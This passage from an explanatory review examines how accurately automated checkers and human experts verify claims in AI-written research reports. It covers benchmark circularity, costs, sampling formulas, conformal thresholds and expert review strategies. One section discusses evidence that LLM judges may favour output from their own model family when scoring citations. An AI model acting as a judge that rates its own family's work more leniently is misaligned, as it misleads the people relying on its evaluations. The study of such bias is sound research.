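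The scoring rule probably also lowered the scores of SAFE and VeriScore. They give a verdict on each atomic claim, and Huang and colleagues marked the whole sentence unsupported if any claim in it failed. A checker that accepts each true fact 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would accept a true sentence with four facts only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), which happens to be SAFE's recall. The older checkers may therefore be considerably better at judging single facts than the table suggests.

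GPT-Researcher has the opposite weakness and accepts almost every claim. Huang and colleagues attribute this to it counting any source on the right topic as support. With deeper search, its accuracy slipped to 68.3%.

These differences would greatly change a published error rate. Among the test claims that the researchers hadn't altered, 27% were unsupported. At the error rates in the table, SAFE would flag about 65% of these claims as unsupported, GPT-Researcher about 7% and DeepFact-Eval about 29%. DeepFact-Eval's figure is close to 27% partly because its misses and false flags nearly cancel out.

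A checker's procedure matters more than the language model it runs on. DeepFact-Eval scored 81.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.5% with the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Even the lower score was higher than any other checker's score with GPT-4.1. The test has only 15 reports, so Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole reports to see how much the results depended on a few of them. The 95% confidence interval for DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher ran from 7 to 23 points.

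### A checker that helped revise the labels

DeepFact-Eval's scores are partly circular, because its own challenges led the experts to revise some of the labels that it now has to match.

In the last round, the experts had to review 182 of the paper's 621 test claims. If these were the claims on which DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 disagreed with the existing label, it matched 71% of the labels before that round and 87% of the final ones. The round therefore probably added at most 16 points to its score. The increase may have been smaller, because some of the disputes may have been over whether a claim was contradicted or inconclusive, a difference that the score ignores.

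The experts became more accurate on the hidden claims in the same round as these revisions, so the checker's objections were often correct. But SAFE, VeriScore and GPT-Researcher were never used to challenge the labels. If GPT-Researcher had found evidence that the experts and DeepFact-Eval both missed, the benchmark would have counted its verdict as a mistake.

Huang and colleagues reply that experts decided every revision. They skipped further audits because no other checker beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. That comparison is their best evidence because revised labels can't have affected it, but it covers only 143 claims, most of them planted errors.

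They also tested DeepFact-Eval on three datasets that other researchers had labelled:

| Dataset | Claims tested | Matched the original labels | Estimate after re-checking disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 55.0% | none |

The figures in the third column don't depend on the researchers' own labels, and the first two are good results for a checker that had to find its own evidence. The estimates in the last column are less convincing, because the researchers re-checked only the claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the original label disagreed. Re-checking in this way can raise a checker's score but not lower it, and it misses any claim that the checker and the label both got wrong.

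For SciFact, the estimate also counts DeepFact-Eval as right on all 12 claims whose supplied evidence didn't justify the label, though such a label can still be correct. For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers re-checked the 36 disagreements themselves, without knowing the source of each verdict, and attributed 32 to faults in the dataset. Re-checking a random sample of the agreements in the same way would have made both estimates more credible.

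### How well audits' own judges match people

Several audits of research agents compared their judge with human annotators before relying on it:

| Audit | Judge | Items compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | 100 support checks | Correlation of 0.62 |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent running on GPT-5-mini | 80 statements | 73% |
| Jeong | Language models | Small spot-check | 0.29 and 0.51, where 0 is chance |
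| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Language model | 50 sentences | 76% |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call their correlation moderate. If the judge and the annotators each said "supported" half the time, a correlation of 0.62 would mean that they agreed on 81% of the checks. About 80,000 automated verdicts rest on that comparison. (The paper also reports a correlation of 0.72, but that is for rating how confident an answer sounds.)

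None of these figures can be used to correct a published rate of unsupported statements, because they don't separate false flags from misses. Wang and colleagues' checker agreed with the human labels on 73% of 80 statements. Suppose the labels were all correct and 30% of the statements were really unsupported. The checker would then report 3% as unsupported if every disagreement were a miss, and 57% if every disagreement were a false flag.

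Some of the disagreements also come from annotators' mistakes. Wang and colleagues had one expert re-check 20 disputed statements, and the expert sided with the checker on 14. However, the expert had help from GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company as the checker's model and might make the same mistakes. If the checker was also right wherever it agreed with the original annotators, its accuracy would be about 90%, but nobody re-checked those agreements. The same is true of Huang and colleagues' outside datasets.

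Jeong's two judges, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with each other much more than with the human annotators. The agreement between the two models was 0.755 on 118 citations. The annotators flagged fewer citations than the models did. They weren't medical experts, so they may have missed real errors, but the models may also both be too strict. Jeong therefore describes the 15.9% rate of citations to the wrong paper as dependent on the judge until experts have checked it.

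### Judges that favour their own model family

LLM judges may also overrate text from their own model family, which Goo and colleagues list among the judges' known faults. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged citations from Microsoft's New Bing with about 85% accuracy, but cautions against reading too much into the score because New Bing also ran on GPT-4.

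The larger audits carry the same risk. OpenAI's agent had the best citation accuracy when Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and the worst of four commercial agents when Du and colleagues used a Gemini model. The OpenAI agent's score barely differed between the audits, while Google's and Perplexity's were about 30 points lower with GPT-5. Favouritism by the judges may have contributed to the change in ranking, but a Gemini judge's bias towards Google's agent could not explain the difference in Perplexity's scores.

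Wang and colleagues tested whether judges favoured their own developer's agent when scoring report quality. Their main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked Google's agent first and OpenAI's third. GPT-5 gave every system a lower score but ranked those two agents the same way. The researchers didn't use a second judge for the factual verdicts.

In DRACO, Perplexity's benchmark, the judge's model family may have affected the rankings. Switching from a Gemini judge to a Claude judge moved Claude Opus 4.5 from below one of OpenAI's agents to above it. The Claude judge might be biased towards Claude's reports, or it might give more credit for something those reports do well.

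Jeong's figures allow a closer look, because both judges assessed citations from the same three models, and one of the three was also a judge. These are the shares that each judge said led to the wrong paper:

| Model that wrote the citations | Citations | GLM-5.1 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |

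GLM-5.1 was stricter than Claude on the other two models' citations but more lenient on its own. Jeong draws no conclusion from this pattern, and the evidence for it is weak because the gap in the last row is about eight citations. Even if GLM-5.1 favoured its own citations, it still rated them the worst of the three sets.

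## What checking costs and how to divide it between machines and people

DeepFact-Eval, the most accurate checking agent in the tests on research reports, processes more than 500,000 tokens (the word fragments companies use to price language models) per claim. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost at $1.16 a claim, nearly 90% of which pays for reading documents. When the agent checks ten related claims together, it shares searches and documents among them, which lowers the cost to $0.21 each. Both estimates use OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 on 23 December 2025, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a budget.

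People cost more than machines. DeepFact-Bench took over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes a claim across all rounds of work. At the average pay of about $30 an hour, that is roughly $13 a claim. Easier material takes less time. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 readers with a set of checking tools reached about six verdicts each in 24 minutes, but they chose their own claims from a single news-style article and didn't have to search a technical literature.

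Narrower checks cost far less than testing whether a claim is true. *DEER* (2025) compares claims only with the pages a report cites. Its checker cost $12.84 per 1,000 claims when it checked them one at a time. Checking up to 20 claims against the same page at once cut that to $3.46, and giving the model only the relevant parts of the page cut it to $0.95. The checker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was the same at $0.95 as at $12.84. For checking whether references exist, *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per reference and language models about 100 times as much. The extra cost is worthwhile mainly where bad references are common or where people filter out the false alarms.

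In 2024, Wei and colleagues presented SAFE as far cheaper than human annotators. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a checker that was over seven times cheaper than SAFE and agreed with human annotators more often. A bigger problem than SAFE's price was its 55.9% accuracy on research reports. In a report with 200 claims, 54 of them unsupported, it would flag about 130 claims, and about 87 of those flags would be wrong. Someone would have to review every flag, so most of the cost would move from the checker to the reviewer.

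### A budget for a report with 200 claims

The table applies the measured error rates to such a report. The 54 unsupported claims correspond to the 27% rate experts found in DeepFact-Bench. All the checkers run on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Cost | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught (of 54) | Sound claims flagged (of 146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | $232 | 83.4% | 41 | 17 |
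| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | $60 | 77.9% | 33 | 17 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | $42 | 76.3% | 30 | 16 |
| GPT-Researcher | $36 | 69.1% | 12 | 2 |

In Huang and colleagues' results, grouping claims lowers the share of unsupported claims caught from about 76% to 56%, while recall on supported claims stays the same. They describe the overall loss of accuracy as minor. A likely reason for the drop is that the agent reads less than a fifth as much per claim when it checks ten together, so it more often misses the detail that would refute a claim. Grouping did no such harm in *DEER*, where the claims in a group all cite the same page.

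Checking claims one at a time costs $190 more than checking them in groups of ten and catches about 11 more errors, which works out to roughly $17 per extra error caught. The extra expense is worthwhile if a missed error would take up more than about 35 minutes of an expert's time.

Having experts do all the work, including three rounds of auditing a checker's objections, would take more than 80 hours and cost about $2,500. Experts reached 90.9% accuracy that way, but this was measured on hidden claims that were mostly planted errors, so it isn't directly comparable to the 83.4% in the table.

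Another option is to run a cheap checker several times. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease and GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against European treatment guidelines. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 confirmed errors, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Each run cost less than two cents per answer, including any corrections.

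Those percentages overestimate the share of all errors found, because the 59 errors include only those that at least one run flagged. Only about half of the flags were genuine errors, and repeated runs also add false flags. False flags matter most if a program acts on them without review. In this study, a model rewrote every flagged claim, and the rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors flagged in the final answers.

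### What a random sample can show

Someone who only wants to know how often an agent makes mistakes can check a random sample of its claims. To estimate an error rate *u* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *u* × (1 − *u*) ÷ *d²*

claims. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 140 claims. DeepFact-Eval would check them for about $160 and experts in about 60 hours. A margin of 2 points would take about 860 claims. The formula covers only the luck of the draw, and a checker's own mistakes can shift the estimate by much more.

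It also assumes that each claim is an independent draw. Huang and colleagues point out that claims within a report are correlated, for example because one bad source can cause errors in several sentences. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of claims from each report and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.1, taking ten claims from each report raises the required sample from 140 claims to about 265, and taking 40 from each raises it to nearly 690. It is therefore better to spread the checks over many reports, with a few claims from each.

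Sampling works much less well for deciding whether one particular report is safe to use. Suppose 4 of its 200 claims are seriously wrong and someone checks 40 at random. The chance of missing all four is

(160 × 159 × 158 × 157) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197),

or about 41%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, the checker would have to examine 105 claims. To have the same chance of finding all four, it would have to examine 198, which is nearly the whole report. Finding no errors in a sample of 40 isn't very reassuring either, because a report with 12 errors would pass that test about 6% of the time.

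Most reports can need correction even when a high percentage of their claims are supported. *DealsFlow* (2026) tests an AI system that writes reports on possible venture capital investments. Two reviewers rated all 240 cited claims in 20 of its reports and found 84.2% fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Six of the 29 corrections added important issues that the reports had left out, which checking a sample of their claims would not have revealed.

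### A threshold that catches a chosen share

Many checkers score each citation and flag those that fall below a cut-off. Goo and colleagues propose a guard that uses a method called conformal calibration to set the cut-off so that the guard catches a chosen share of unsupported citations.

The method starts with a calibration set of citations that people have already found to be unsupported. The checker gives each one a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for citations that look better supported, and a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If there are *n* scores and the user will tolerate missing a share *α* of the unsupported citations, the threshold is the score in position

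*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guard then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the guard flags it.

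This reasoning holds however accurate the checker is. A poor checker can still catch 90% of the unsupported citations, but it has to flag more sound ones. The "+ 1" matters when the calibration set is small. With 25 cases, the formula picks the 24th score. In Goo and colleagues' tests, this caught 92%, while taking the 90th percentile caught 85%. By 200 cases, the two methods were almost equal. The guaranteed 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the catch rate with any one set can be lower.

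With a 90% target, the guard flagged 2.5% of citations from models working alone, 3.3% from OpenScholar and 6.1% from PaperQA2. For a report with 200 citations, that leaves about 5 to 12 to review. Nobody labelled these citations by hand, so it isn't clear how many of the flagged ones were sound.

The guarantee fails if the new unsupported citations are harder to recognise than the calibration cases. Goo and colleagues calibrated on answers paired with the wrong passages from the right paper, which their checker scored at 0.20 on average. They then applied the threshold to unsupported claims from SciFact, where the passage is on the right topic but contradicts the claim. These scored 0.50 on average, and the threshold caught only 37% of them, against a target of 90%. When the target was raised to 98%, it still caught only 61%.

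A threshold based on the SciFact cases restored the 90% catch rate but flagged about 46% of the citations from the AI systems, so a reviewer would have to look at around 92 of 200. Goo and colleagues chose SciFact as a hard test, so the number in practice is probably between 5 and 92.

They recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from the system under review and recalibrating on those. Taken literally, this can't fix a threshold that is too low. Every flagged citation scores at or below the old threshold, so a new threshold taken from those scores can't be higher. The labels should come from a random sample that includes citations the guard accepted. If 10% of citations are unsupported, 200 random labels yield only about 20 unsupported citations to calibrate on. The formula still works with 20, but there is roughly a 7% chance that the resulting threshold catches less than 80%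 of unsupported citations.

Before sending a flagged citation to a person, the guard looks for a better source among the passages the AI system had retrieved, a step called re-attribution. A simple program called BM25 ranks the passages by the words they share with the claim, and the checker tests the top one. If that passage passes, the guard changes the citation but not the sentence. In one case, a claim about attacks that reveal leaked information cited a passage that said only that word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. BM25 found another passage that described such an attack, which passed the check.

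On questions with known supporting passages, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 3% for a random choice. The language models that had written the answers did so 51% to 76% of the time. BM25's rate fell to 30% in the quarter of cases where the claim and its source had the fewest words in common.

Re-attribution saves less work than you would expect from these figures, because most of the flagged claims in real output had no supporting passage to cite instead. It can also introduce mistakes. At its usual setting, the checker accepts about half of the unsupported claims in SciFact, so some repaired citations will still be wrong, and no person will see them. The guarantee covers only whether the guard flags a bad citation, so it does not ensure that the repair is right.

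### How much expert time auditing takes

Experts who audit a checker review only the disputed claims, so the work on the 621 test claims in DeepFact-Bench shrank as follows:

| Stage | Claims to review | Share of expert time | Minutes per claim | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 17 | 60.8% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 9 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 5 | 85.3% |
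| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 5 | 90.9% |

(The minutes are estimates that assume the test claims took their proportional share of the 400 hours.)

The three audits took about a third of the experts' time and produced all the improvement. The audits became quicker partly because there were fewer disputes and partly because the experts already knew the reports and the evidence.

Huang and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the experts had audited only a random share of the disputes in each round:

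| Share of disputes audited | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Skipping a quarter of the disputes lowered accuracy by 7 points after one round but only 1.4 points (two of the 143 hidden claims) after three. Auditing half of the disputes for three rounds reached the same accuracy as auditing all of them for two. Skipping disputes therefore reduces accuracy most for a team that plans only one round. The calculation reuses decisions the experts had already made, so it can't show whether they would have judged more carefully with fewer disputes to review.

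These times can be used to estimate the expert hours needed for a mixed approach, in which a machine checks every claim and experts review only those it flags. For the 200-claim report, DeepFact-Eval would cost $232 and flag about 58 claims. Reviewing them would take about 9 hours at 9 minutes each, but it could take 16 hours at 17 minutes each, because a new reviewer would not have already studied the claims, as the experts in the audits had. Both estimates are far below the 80 hours or more needed for the full procedure, but 13 unsupported claims would remain among those the machine accepted.

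*FactReview* (2026) measured the time saved directly, but in peer review of scientific papers rather than in checking AI-written reports. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers, with each paper going to a different student in each condition. Students given a report from the FactReview system took 24.8 minutes per paper and identified 9.4 issues from the study's reference set. Those working alone took 95.6 minutes and identified 5.6, and those using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took 33.7 minutes and identified 7.1. These times exclude any wait for the FactReview reports, which the researchers generated in advance. The model calls for FactReview cost $3.20 per paper.

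### Choosing what an expert sees

If experts can't review every claim, someone has to choose which ones they see. Huang and colleagues chose by combining importance with risk. They rated importance from 1 (an irrelevant remark) to 5 (a claim on which the report's whole argument depends). Their example quota takes 40% of the sample from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3 and 5% from level 2.

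Within each level, claims that an automated checker had flagged were more likely to be sampled. Suppose a level has 10 flagged claims and 50 others, and each flagged claim has three times the weight of an unflagged one. The chance that the first pick is flagged then rises from 17% to 38% (30 in 80). Unflagged claims can still be picked, which offers some protection against errors the checker missed. Estimating the whole report's error rate requires reweighting the results.

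Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider how easily they can fix an error. They rank each answer by

risk × ease of repair × impact ÷ cost of review.

The test used 720 short answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the lowest share possible. But the full formula selected about 102 errors that a simple rule could repair, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

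The gain came from giving priority to easy errors. In one run, the formula sent nearly all of the wrong numbers for review but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding. When errors were weighted by severity, the formula left more harm in place than the risk ranking did. The experiment had no human reviewers, and its rules counted every scope error as impossible to repair, although an expert can often fix one by adding a qualifier. In *DealsFlow*, 12 of the 29 corrections qualified an overstated or partly supported claim, which made this the most common type. A formula that gives such claims the lowest priority seems a poor choice for research reports.

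Another way to choose claims for people to review is to look for disagreement between checkers, which costs little. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rejudge 300 claims that their checker had accepted, and it disputed 11. A practising internist then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27%), compared with two of the 89 (2.2%). GPT-5.4's judgements, which also covered 606 flagged claims, cost $6.34 in total, or less than a cent per claim.

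With only 11 disputed claims, the true share of errors among them could be from about 10% to 57%, but even 10% is above the 2.2% estimated for the other 289 claims. At that rate, the 289 claims contained six or seven errors, so reviewing only the disputed claims would find about a third of all the errors with less than 4% of the work. The remaining errors were in claims that both models had accepted, and the researchers could estimate their number only because the internist had also checked a random sample of those claims.
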